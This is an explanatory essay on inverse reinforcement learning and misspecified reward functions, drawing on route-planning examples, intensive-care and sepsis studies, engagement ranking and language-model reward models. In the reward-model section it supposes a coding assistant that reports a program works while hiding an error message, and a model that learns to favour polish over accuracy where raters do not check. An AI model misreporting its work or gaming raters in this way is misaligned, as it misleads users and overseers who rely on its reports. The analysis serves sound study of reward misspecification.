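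Small errors in a reward can add up when they are repeated. The average car trip in Google's data covers about 100 stretches of road, so if the reward is off by the equivalent of 6 seconds on each one, the error can reach 10 minutes over a trip. The error cancels out when the routes being compared have the same number of stretches, as they might in the city that supplied the data, but not when a new motorway replaces 100 short stretches with five long ones. With discounting, the most a planner can lose grows as the planner gives more weight to the future. This maximum loss is 40 times the largest error in any single reward when γ is 0.95, as in the earlier calculation, but 2,000 times when γ is 0.999.

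A learned reward doesn't always carry over to a new place. Barnes and colleagues used Google's data to train a separate reward function for each region, and accuracy fell when they used one region's function in another. They conclude that drivers in different regions have different preferences. This may be true, but the functions may also reflect local map errors like the Nottingham gate.

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review IRL and related methods for modelling travel. They find little evidence on how well these methods predict responses to real interventions or transfer from one road network to another. They warn that a reward function that reproduces current behaviour may not predict the effect of a toll or a road closure.

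In one example, a parent on the way to work avoids a toll road. She may dislike paying, have to drop a child at school by a fixed time, have no car, not know about the road, or be avoiding traffic. The GPS may also have failed to record part of her trip. A flexible enough reward function can reproduce the detour in all six cases. But if the city abolishes the toll, a parent who disliked paying may switch to the road, while one who has to drop a child at school will not.

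Economists have long faced the same problem. Rawat and Rust distinguish models that summarise behaviour from models that infer preferences. A summary can be enough to predict the effect of a new policy if similar policies have varied enough in the past. For example, a city that has often changed its tolls may be able to predict the effect of a new toll from how drivers responded to earlier ones.

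Denmark had no such history with its tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and simulated other tax rates. According to their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A summary of behaviour can't provide such a prediction. Rawat and Rust don't report that Denmark tried the policy, however, so the prediction has not been tested as far as their account shows.

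A route planner's advice can also change the environment. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 minutes when few people use it, and one minute longer for every 100 extra cars. If an app sends 2,000 drivers there, the shortcut will take 40 minutes, longer than the main road. The app could have inferred every driver's preferences correctly and still given bad advice. Tran and colleagues therefore say that predicting such effects also requires a model of how travellers affect one another.

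### When the system knows more than the driver

The false reward makes the commuter lose time even while the main road is open. A navigation app has data showing that the shortcut takes 20 minutes. If it relies on her inferred reward function, it does not tell her this, and she loses 10 minutes every morning.

This is consistent with the guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues rely on, which is only that the system will do as well as the person it learned from. Her trips average 29.9 minutes, and so do those of a system that matches her. This may be enough for a robot that copies an expert. But people use a navigation app because it has more information about the roads than they do, and a system that reproduces their choices wastes that information.

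An analyst who leaves the shortcut off the driver's list of options avoids the error, and the planner can then combine the driver's reward function with its own travel-time data. But GPS records don't show which roads the driver knew about.

Pooled data can help when people know different things. If a driver doesn't know about a shortcut but most drivers in her area use it, a reward function fitted to all of them will favour it, and she will benefit from what they know. Pooling doesn't help with a road that hardly anyone knows about, and it also mixes other people's tastes into the reward function used for her.

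The same problem arises when the system can do more than the person. Suppose a woman avoids a steep lane because she finds hill starts difficult. An analyst whose model leaves out this difficulty will infer that she dislikes the lane. A self-driving car that uses the inferred reward function will avoid the lane too, even though the car has no trouble with hills and she wouldn't mind being driven up it.

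### Regret, and what happens when a planner searches harder

The cost of a wrong reward function is its regret, here the true value of the best available policy minus that of the policy the system chose. Write V for the true value of a policy and V̂ for its value under the inferred reward function. Then

regret = [V(best) − V̂(best)] + [V̂(best) − V̂(chosen)] + [V̂(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The first bracket is how much the system undervalues the best policy, and the last is how much it overvalues the one it chose. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the system picks the policy with the highest inferred value. For the commuter after the closure, the brackets are 33, −8 and 0, so the regret is 25 minutes. Before the closure, they were 33, −23 and 0, so the regret was 10 minutes.

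Only two policies appear in this formula, so a small average error doesn't help much if the error for one of those two is large. Suppose there are 1,000 routes to her office. One takes 60 minutes and the rest take 30. The inferred reward function is exactly right about the 30-minute routes but treats the 60-minute one as if it took 20, because the only people recorded on it were tourists enjoying the view. The average error is 2.4 seconds per route.

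The harm from this error depends on how strongly the planner optimises. The table compares planners that choose among whole routes using the Boltzmann formula against one that always takes the route with the highest inferred reward.

| Planner | Trips on the 60-minute route | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 per minute | 0.7% | 0.2 minutes |
| β = 0.5 per minute | 13% | 3.9 minutes |
| β = 1 per minute | 96% | 28.7 minutes |
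| Always the highest inferred reward | 100% | 30 minutes |

Every row uses the same reward function. A planner that chooses as randomly as the commuter was assumed to will rarely pick the route whose reward is wrong, but one that always looks for the best route will pick it every time. Google's planner also serves the path with the highest reward. Its vast number of recorded trips reduces the risk on busy roads, but the reward for a road with only a few recorded trips can still be misleading.

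Random errors have a similar effect when the system considers many options. Suppose 1,000 routes all take 30 minutes, and the inferred values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. On average, the route that looks best will look almost 10 minutes faster than it is. With 10 routes, the difference is less than 5 minutes. If another route really takes 25 minutes, the system will usually still pick one of the 1,000 that only looks faster. More options can therefore leave the driver worse off, even though the reward function is no less accurate.

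### Which uses can tolerate which errors

Describing what people do is the least demanding use of an inferred reward function. A city that wants to summarise traffic patterns can use the commuter's false reward function, because it reproduces her trips. But if the city reports that residents dislike the shortcut, it makes a false claim about their preferences.

A wrong reward can still give good predictions if the cause of the error persists. The false dislike of the shortcut is good enough to forecast next month's traffic, but not what drivers will do after the city puts up a sign for it. Tran and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade the evidence. Trips left out of the training data test prediction for the same people on the same network, and a test in another city shows whether the model transfers. To check whether a method has recovered what people want, researchers need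 interventions, or data from a process whose true rewards they know.

An error in the inferred reward does not affect the advice if it is too small to change which option looks best. Before the closure, the shortcut was 10 minutes faster than the main road, so an app that inferred a dislike worth 9 minutes would still have recommended the shortcut. After the closure, the shortcut is 25 minutes faster than the detour, so the app can be wrong by up to 25 minutes without harm. A closure can therefore make advice better as well as worse. With an inferred dislike of 15 minutes, the app would have given the wrong advice before the closure and the right advice after it.

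A wrong β is more harmful here than when IRL infers every reward from the same choices. The app infers how bad the shortcut is from her behaviour but measures the detour in minutes, so β determines how many minutes the shortcut is equivalent to. With β = 0.2 per minute, the shortcut seems as bad as 53 minutes and the app chooses the detour, but with β = 0.4 it seems as bad as 41 minutes and the app chooses the shortcut. Anyone who combines inferred preferences with measured times or prices therefore needs a good estimate of β, even when advising only one person.

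A driver who gets bad advice can ignore it, especially if the app shows her the travel times. A system that acts for her removes this check. It also needs a more accurate reward function, because it may plan many steps ahead, choose among options she has never considered and do things that nobody can easily undo. Suppose the council uses the inferred rewards to decide which roads to keep, and turns the shortcut into a car park because drivers seem to dislike it. The commuter loses the chance to save 10 minutes a day, and her driving can no longer reveal the mistake.

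## What records of doctors, online users and annotators have shown

Many of the experiments described so far used simulated people, so they test IRL only on errors that were programmed in. Real people also pause, change their minds and react to things that no sensor recorded. Rewards inferred from their records are harder to check, because nobody knows the true rewards.

### Demonstrations by people and by programs

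Researchers can compare human and program demonstrations directly by training the same imitation learning algorithm on each. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, as part of a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. They had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained program for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. As in adversarial IRL, the imitator's reward depends on D, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator.

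The best formula for turning D into a reward was ln D − ln(1 − D) when the demonstrations came from the program and −ln(1 − D) when they came from humans. If the classifier is perfect, the first formula makes the imitator minimise a KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the imitator enters a state that the demonstrator never visited. The second makes it minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

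Orsini and colleagues suspect that the limit helps because the imitator couldn't match the human operator exactly. The operator could stop when the task seemed done and sometimes took more than 200 steps, while the imitator's attempts always lasted exactly 200. Showing the classifier actions as well as states improved the results for most tasks demonstrated by a program, but worsened them with human demonstrations. The classifier also learned the quirks of the human data too easily, and preventing this took stronger measures.

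People also stop to think, which can mislead IRL as well as imitation. Suppose someone stands at a door for 19 steps, working out how to grip the handle, and turns it on the 20th. If the recorded state doesn't change during the pause, an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 infers that standing still is worth ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, more than turning the handle. This error wouldn't appear in tests with synthetic demonstrations from a program that has already learned the task, because the program doesn't pause.

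Two tasks are too few for a general conclusion, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the difference came from how the data were collected, because the imitator couldn't end an attempt early. The score also didn't quite match the operator's goal. The door task gives the most reward for a fully open door, but the operator sometimes stopped slightly before that.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested several methods on human demonstrations in Lunar Lander, and the standard ones appeared unable to learn from them. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) found that human demonstrations can work better than synthetic ones. Robots trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for robots trained on the same number of successful synthetic demonstrations. In one group of tasks, limiting the synthetic movements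 to human speeds and rotations closed only 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap.

By contrast, *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same ranking of methods with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones. Every method scored lower with the human demonstrations, but the best method's score fell the least. The only human demonstrator was one of the researchers, so this is modest evidence that synthetic demonstrations can be used to choose the best method for learning from people.

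People and programs can earn similar scores while making different mistakes. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), human demonstrations of driving through an intersection earned an average reward of 12.3, and synthetic demonstrations with random noise earned 13.1. But random noise pushes a car left as often as right, while a nervous driver may brake too early every time. The paper treats tests on real people as essential because synthetic data may never include the mistakes people make.

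All these studies measured how well a machine performed a task, and none compared an inferred reward with what the demonstrator wanted. They give IRL researchers a reason not to rely on simulated people, but they don't show how wrong rewards inferred from real people are.

A person may also react to something that the learner can't see. When *IGDrivSim* (2024) restricted what a simulated car could observe, the car struggled to learn good driving just from recordings of human drivers. Hospital records have the same problem, because a doctor at the bedside sees more than the database contains.

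### Seven weights for a ventilator

Intensive-care units record vital signs, test results and treatments in great detail. An analyst can treat each patient's condition as a state and each treatment as an action, then use IRL to infer what the doctors were trying to achieve.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied IRL to decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give them. They used 707 admissions from a Boston hospital's public database. They took the parts of the reward function, such as keeping vital signs within a normal range, from clinical guidelines and used IRL to infer seven weights for how much each part mattered. They used Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method with the Boltzmann-rational model.

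Two of the seven inferred weights, the penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator (0.28) and the reward for stable vital signs (0.26), were about twice as large as they would be if all seven were equal. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give these two goals priority. But a policy based on the inferred weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' decisions in the test data, and one based on equal weights matched 53.5%. We can't tell from such a small difference which weights are closer to the doctors' own.

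The records were evidence against some weights. Policies trained on three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of decisions. One of these sets was closer to equal weights than the inferred set was. The three policies also learned slowly and unstably, so the learning algorithm may explain part of their poor performance.

The choice between the two best sets could matter to a patient. The smallest inferred weight, 0.02, was on the penalty for putting someone back on the ventilator, compared with 0.14 under equal weights. Taken literally, this means that doctors hardly mind putting patients back on. A planner that used this weight and also heavily penalised every extra hour of ventilation could take patients off too early.

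Agreement with doctors is also a doubtful sign of good care, because the IRL policy agreed with them more often in cases that had gone worse. It matched 63.4% of sedation decisions for patients who went on the ventilator more than once, but only 44.5% for those who came off successfully the first time. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to experts' rewards being harder to infer.

The data also differed from what the doctors knew. Some measurements, such as blood acidity, were taken only every few hours, and Yu and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates at ten-minute intervals. Some of these estimates drew on later measurements, so an analyst may wrongly assume that a doctor knew about a change before the laboratory had reported it.

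### What the doctors saw and the database missed

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the opposite problem. Patients with low blood pressure do best on treatment A, and those with high blood pressure on treatment B. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose the right treatment. But the database leaves out blood pressure, so the patients look identical to the analyst, who sees 25% of them receive A and 75% receive B.

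Conventional IRL infers that B is better and treats a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. At β = 1, the inferred advantage of B is ln 3, or about 1.1. A system that acted on this result would give everyone B, the wrong treatment for one patient in four.

The doctors may have made mistakes or known something that isn't in the data. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were close to optimal and ask how much information must then be missing. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the doctors' actions look optimal, but it doesn't try to recover the missing facts.

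They represent everything missing about patient n by a list of numbers zₙ, which changes that patient's reward function:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a), with the sum over k from 1 to K

Here x is the recorded state, a is the treatment, r̄ is a reward function shared by all patients, and the μₖ are reference points among the recorded states. The weight κ is close to 1 when the patient's state is near a reference point and falls towards 0 with distance, so each number in zₙ makes one treatment more or less attractive in one kind of situation. This form also makes the size of zₙ meaningful. If the model could multiply zₙ by any weight, it could use tiny numbers and huge weights, and the size of zₙ would not measure how much was missing.

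The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set every zₙ to zero and infer r̄ with the maximal causal entropy model. This explains as much as possible from the recorded data alone.
2. Freeze r̄ and adjust each patient's zₙ to explain the remaining treatments, with a penalty that keeps zₙ small. Another penalty keeps the predictions for zₙ = 0 close to those from the first step, so that any improvement has to come from zₙ.
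3. Add up the absolute values of the numbers in each zₙ, and average the totals over all patients.

In the blood pressure example, suppose each patient receives one treatment and the model should assign that treatment a probability of 88%. The model has to shift the comparison between A and B by 3.1 for a patient with low blood pressure and by 0.9 for one with high blood pressure, an average of about 1.4. If the doctors had instead ignored blood pressure and chosen A at random for a quarter of patients, the records and the method's result would be the same. The method therefore measures how much information is missing only if the doctors' choices were close to optimal.

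Several decisions about the same patient can help to separate these explanations. Benac and colleagues penalise the adjustment zₙ once per patient, so a single adjustment can explain ten similar decisions. A small zₙ is enough if some patients always receive A and others always receive B, but random switching between A and B for the same patient needs a larger one. However, a doctor who always favours A out of habit would look the same as one who has noticed a relevant fact about the patient.

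### A cancer simulator and 1,684 admissions

Benac and colleagues first checked the method on navigation tasks, where they knew what was missing. In one task, a hidden fact determined whether the simulated traveller turned left or right at the centre of the map. Conventional IRL matched 67.9% of the actions, and the new method matched 99.6% with an average size of 1.2. The size was 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on its own hidden fact. The size therefore reflected how much was hidden rather than how many decisions it affected.

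The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour over 30 months, with a monthly decision on whether to give chemotherapy. The researchers generated 500 courses of treatment and hid different parts of the patient's condition from the analyst. Their other medical test used records of 1,684 real intensive-care admissions of adults with low blood pressure. Doctors could give a drug that narrows the blood vessels, fluid through a drip, both or neither. The records covered 14 clinical measurements and the time, with about 100,000 steps in total.

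| Data | What the analyst could see | Actions matched by conventional IRL | Actions matched by the new method | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | Everything except dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time, dormant tissue and damaged dormant tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
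| Intensive care | Time and measurements that predict little | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the simulator, the size of zₙ rose as the researchers hid more useful information. When only the time was visible, conventional IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the new method made its largest adjustments near those months.

The intensive-care results follow the same pattern. Adding useful measurements cut the size by more than half, while adding measurements that predict little barely changed it. Even with everything in the database, conventional IRL left over a third of the treatments unmatched. Benac and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used bedside information that the database doesn't contain.

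The rise from 63% to 89% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the algorithm fits each patient's zₙ to the same treatments it is then tested on. With 30 reference points and four possible treatments, zₙ contains 120 numbers, while the average patient has only about 60 recorded steps. The penalty pushes most of these numbers towards zero, but a model this flexible would improve the match even if some of the treatments were arbitrary. Benac and colleagues used one set of records per experiment and gave no error bars, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other patients.

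The method can flag a problem with an inferred reward, but it doesn't correct it. The shared reward r̄ is the same as in conventional IRL, so in the blood pressure example it still favours B for everyone. Benac and colleagues suggest treating a large zₙ as a reason to collect better data or to use methods designed for missing observations.

### Has an inferred reward treated anyone?

None of these studies used an inferred reward to treat a patient. Benac and colleagues want to describe how doctors decide. Yu and colleagues say their weights could suggest new treatment protocols, but they list problems to solve first, including noisy data and the lack of an accurate model of how patients respond.

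Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, drop the assumption that doctors are close to optimal, noting that even a patient who survives may have received some poor treatment. Their system uses clinical rules to identify clearly bad decisions, learns policies of three levels of quality, and infers a reward function that ranks those policies correctly. Using records of 19,711 sepsis patients, they estimated that the resulting policy would reduce mortality by 19.6% compared with the best rival method.

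That figure is an estimate from past records, and missing observations can distort such estimates too. Suppose some patients look very ill in a way the database doesn't capture, and a drug lowers their mortality from 40% to 30%. Doctors give the drug to all of these patients and to nobody else, and 10% of the others die. An analyst who can't see who looked ill finds a mortality of 30% with the drug and 10% without it. The analyst would then estimate a mortality of 10% for a policy of never giving the drug, although that policy would raise mortality among the sickest patients from 30% to 40%.

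Reviews of the wider field describe little clinical use. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine* reports that few hospitals use reinforcement learning, partly because models trained on old records may fail when patients or clinical practices change. According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, researchers have mostly used these models to generate hypotheses, and bedside use is still a long way off. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* calls for testing models on new patients before deploying them.

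The evidence from medicine therefore shows errors but no known harm. In the simulators, where the researchers knew what information they had hidden, conventional IRL made the decisions look less consistent than they were. In real intensive care, it left many treatments unexplained, though nobody knows how many reflected missing information and how many were mistakes. It is reasonable to fear that a patient would be harmed if a hospital followed such a reward, but this remains a conjecture.

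### Clicks and second thoughts

Online services routinely act on inferred preferences. Those that rank posts or videos by expected engagement usually predict clicks, shares and viewing time directly instead of running an IRL algorithm. But a service that takes engagement as a sign of what users want makes the same assumption as an analyst who treats every choice as an expression of preference.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examine this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. The platform's operator wants to make her happy but can observe only her engagement. More engagement can leave her better or worse off, depending on what kind of change to the content produced it.

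In a simplified example, each video lasts a minute, and a minute spent on something else is worth 1 to the user. The first five videos are worth 2 each and the rest are worth nothing. If she were fully in control, she would stop after five and be better off by 5 than if she had watched none. But from the fifth video onwards, each one has some chance of drawing her into the next before she has thought about it.

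| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Chance of being drawn into another | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 4 |
| Better videos | 10 | 50% | 11 minutes | 9 |
| More tempting videos | 5 | 90% | 14 minutes | −4 |

Both changes to the feed increase engagement. A platform that compares session lengths will choose the more tempting videos, which leave her worse off than if she had never opened the app. It could make this mistake without bad motives, by sincerely taking viewing time as a measure of her happiness.

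A user who understands her own weakness may delete the app, just as someone who knows she would skip the gym may never buy a membership. The platform would see her engagement fall to zero, but it might not connect this with a change that had made all her earlier sessions longer.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what real users said they wanted. Their pre-registered audit compared Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicted engagement, with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

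The engagement algorithm showed users more emotionally charged posts, and more posts hostile to the other political side, than a feed that didn't try to infer their preferences. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about people on that side. They also said they didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected over those in the other feed.

Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if a platform ranked posts by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less content that was angry, partisan or hostile, but it might show users more posts that agreed with their existing views. A user may correctly report that she prefers such posts and still be worse informed from seeing them.

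Of these records, the audit comes closest to demonstrating harm, because people on a large platform reported feeling worse after seeing what the algorithm had chosen. It doesn't establish whether those feelings lasted or changed how people treated anyone. It does show that engagement and stated preference can diverge in practice, so an analyst can't assume that one is a substitute for the other. This doesn't mean that Twitter misread its users. The algorithm may have predicted their engagement very accurately, which may be what a company that earns money from engagement wants.

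### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models also learn rewards from people's choices. They show annotators two answers to the same question and record which one each prefers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry rule. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

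exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1. Yu and colleagues used the same formula for doctors, who chose among eight combinations of ventilation and sedation rather than two answers. Each whole answer gets a single score, so there are no later steps to discount, and the theorems about discount rates and transition dynamics don't apply directly. But the assumption about how people choose still applies, as do the consequences of getting it wrong.

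If annotators follow the rule but with a different β than assumed, the scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale. Inattention can reverse the order. Suppose an annotator values accuracy at 3 and a polished style at 1, and compares an accurate but plain answer with a polished but inaccurate one. If she checks the facts, the accurate answer is better by 2 and she picks it 88% of the time. If she doesn't, she notices only the style and picks the accurate answer 27% of the time.

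If the annotator checks the facts in one comparison out of five, she picks the accurate answer 39% of the time overall. The reward model then scores the polished, inaccurate answer 0.44 higher, although she would prefer the accurate one by 2 if she checked. Because the developers train the language model to get high scores, it could learn to put polish before accuracy wherever annotators are unlikely to check.

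A different error arises when developers pool the choices of people who disagree. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer answer A by 3, perhaps because it contains a joke, and 45% find the joke offensive and prefer B by 6. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 52.5% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher by 0.1, even though the average preference is for B by about 1. Fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to each group separately would have recovered how strongly each felt. When the choices are pooled, the second group's stronger preference counts for little more than it would in a majority vote.

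Averaging isn't obviously the right way to settle such a disagreement, since it assumes that one person's 6 means twice as much as another person's 3. But a developer who pools the data also settles the disagreement, perhaps without noticing. Nobody can tell from a single score that the annotators disagreed, because a result of 52.5% could also come from annotators who are all almost indifferent.

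Annotators may also lack information they need, whereas in intensive care the doctor knew things that the analyst didn't. For example, a coding assistant may report that a program works and leave out an error message. If an annotator doesn't see the error and prefers this report to an honest one, the reward model will learn to score the omission highly, even though she would object to it if she knew.

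These worked examples show only that a wrong annotator model can reverse a preference. How often this happens depends on how real annotators read, disagree and make mistakes. Whether the error would harm the people who later use the language model is also uncertain, because a developer may catch it in other tests.

Developers can measure some of these mistakes by including comparisons whose right answer they already know. If annotators pick the accurate answer only 39% of the time when the instructions tell them to put accuracy first, the developer learns that they aren't checking accuracy. Shah and colleagues similarly used known rewards to learn a simulated person's biases. This is much harder with questions of taste or politics, where nobody can supply the right answer in advance.

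## The case for acting cautiously on an imperfect reward

Better models of people reduce misspecification, but Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model will be free of it. If they are right, designers should build systems that still act acceptably when the inferred reward function is somewhat wrong. Such a system might plan for the worst case, keep several candidate reward functions, ask for more revealing evidence or let a person overrule it. Each method relaxes one assumption but still depends on another.

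### Planning for a different world

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner whose environment works differently from the demonstrator's. For example, a self-driving car may learn from recordings of a car with different brakes. They use the maximal causal entropy model, with rewards that depend only on the state, and the learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did. Compared with learning from a demonstrator in its own environment, they prove that the learner loses at most

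γ × Rmax × D / (1 − γ)²

Here Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in any state. D is the sum of the differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, for the action where they differ most.

Suppose a tunnel jams on 10% of the demonstrator's trips and 11% of the learner's. The chances of a jam and of a clear run each differ by 0.01, so D is 0.02. If Rmax is 1 and γ is 0.95, the limit is 7.6, while the best and worst policies could differ by up to 40. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 198 out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing. Viano and colleagues show that their bound is tight, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

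This bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong dynamics. Viano and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of a learner that goes where the demonstrator went, but they don't claim that the learner has found the right reward function.

Viano and colleagues' robust algorithm trains the learner against an opponent that picks the worst dynamics from a chosen set. Each option in the set mixes the learner's own dynamics, with weight α, and any other dynamics, with weight 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a tunnel that normally jams on 10% of trips could jam on anywhere from 9% to 19%. In training, the opponent takes over the learner's actions 10% of the time. In their simulations, the algorithm performed more steadily than the standard entropy method when the dynamics differed.

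Someone still has to choose α. If the set is too small, it may not include the real mismatch, and if it is too large, the learner may avoid usable tunnels. The method also assumes that the demonstrator acts well in their own environment, so it doesn't protect against misreading a driver who avoids the tunnel because she wrongly believes it always jams.

A later method, RIME, learns one policy from demonstrations in several environments and uses that policy everywhere. Villin and colleagues compared it with their own method, which infers a reward function and uses it to plan in each new environment. When the training environments all differed clearly from one another, the worst loss in new environments averaged 0.05 for RIME and 0.03 for their method. When the training environments differed unevenly, the losses were 0.24 and 0.14. The simulated demonstrators followed the entropy model exactly,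 which favours methods that infer a reward.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An IRL algorithm usually returns a single reward function even when many fit the evidence. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticize most methods for picking one arbitrarily and planning as if it were true, without estimating how much worse the resulting plan might be. The alternative is to keep the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the evidence.

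In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build this set of reward functions without a model of how people choose. They need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function stays in the set if, under that function, no demonstrator falls short by more than their limit.

Suppose a driver takes road A on 88% of mornings and road B on the rest, and her choices lose her at most 1 minute a morning on average. If B is better by g minutes, she loses 0.88g, so g can't exceed 1.1. If A is better by g minutes, she loses 0.12g, so g can't exceed 8.3. A is therefore between 1.1 minutes worse and 8.3 minutes better than B. A second driver with the same tastes and the same limit takes A on only 40% of mornings. If A is better by g minutes, she loses 0.6g, so g can't exceed 1.7. Together,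 the two drivers' choices narrow the range to between 1.1 minutes worse and 1.7 minutes better. This calculation doesn't need a value for β.

Extra demonstrators can never enlarge the set of candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators' mistakes differ in the right ways, the set can shrink until every reward function in it makes the truly best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

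The experiments tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten a trip. In one test, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal, so most of the people recorded at any given portal ignored it. A method that maximises likelihood tends to treat this as evidence against using the portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, where zero is ideal.

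| What demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Entropy model | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Entropy model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a small language model to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools. Each of the five demonstrators knew how to use one tool. With demonstrations from all five, the feasible-set method scored the right sequence above a nearly right one 75% of the time. The entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from giving every sequence the same score.

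The demonstrators were all programs, and the researchers supplied the limits. With real people, it is hard to know how far someone falls short without already knowing what they want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with generous limits, then tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. The commuter who doesn't know about the shortcut loses almost 10 minutes a morning, so a limit of 1 minute would be too tight and would remove her true reward function from the set.

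### How a cautious planner chooses

Even a small feasible set can contain useless reward functions, such as one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues select a reward function that separates the demonstrators as far as possible from a baseline policy known to be worse. Lazzati and Metelli instead plan for the whole set:

choose the plan x that minimises the maximum, over every R in the set, of loss(R, x)

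Using the worst case avoids assuming that anyone knows how probable each reward function is. The loss that remains after the best choice measures how uninformative the evidence is for that purpose. If this loss is too large, the planner needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose the commuter's main road has closed, and an app must send her down the 20-minute shortcut or on a 45-minute detour. Instead of relying on a single value of β, the app considers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.4 per minute. Her record then implies that the shortcut is as bad to her as 41 to 53 minutes on the main road. On these estimates, the shortcut could be anywhere from 8 minutes worse for her than the detour to 4 minutes better. The cautious choice is the detour, which is supposed to guarantee that she loses at most 4 minutes, but she actually loses 25.

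The guarantee fails because every reward function in the set assumes that she knows both routes. If the app also allows that she may never have heard of the shortcut, the range for the shortcut becomes 20 to 53 minutes. The detour could now be 25 minutes worse than the shortcut, while the shortcut could still be only 8 minutes worse than the detour, so the cautious choice becomes the shortcut. But enlarging the set further can lead to a bad choice again. If the app includes a phobia that makes the shortcut as bad as 200 minutes, it will choose the detour, however rare such phobias are.

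The same approach applies to reporting a preference. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm for estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. When the loss is the size of the error, the safest estimate is the midpoint of the possible range, even though the midpoint itself may not fit the evidence. If β must be either 0.2 or 0.4, the commuter's record implies that she prefers the main road by either 23 or 11 minutes. The midpoint of 17 minutes is compatible with neither value of β, but it is wrong by at most about 6 minutes.

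### Choosing where to watch

More informative observations can shrink the set of possible rewards. Villin and colleagues' learner first observes the demonstrator in each available environment. It then takes the next demonstration where it estimates that behaviour would depend most on the still-uncertain parts of the reward function. In their maze experiment, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that kept cycling through the mazes did after 100.

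Villin and colleagues' guarantee extends to some demonstrators who don't follow the assumed model, but only if another reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A wrong assumption about how random the demonstrator's choices are can meet this condition, because someone who is 10% more consistent than assumed behaves as if all their rewards were 10% larger. Villin and colleagues prove that the limit on the extra loss grows with the square of the error, and that more demonstrations don't reduce it.

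Suppose a driver is choosing between two roads, the better road is worth 2 more to her, and the learner assumes β = 1. By Villin and colleagues' measure, which includes a reward for randomness, the loss is about 0.002 if her true β is 1.1 and 0.007 if it is 1.2. Doubling the error makes the loss nearly four times as large. A planner that always took the better road would lose nothing.

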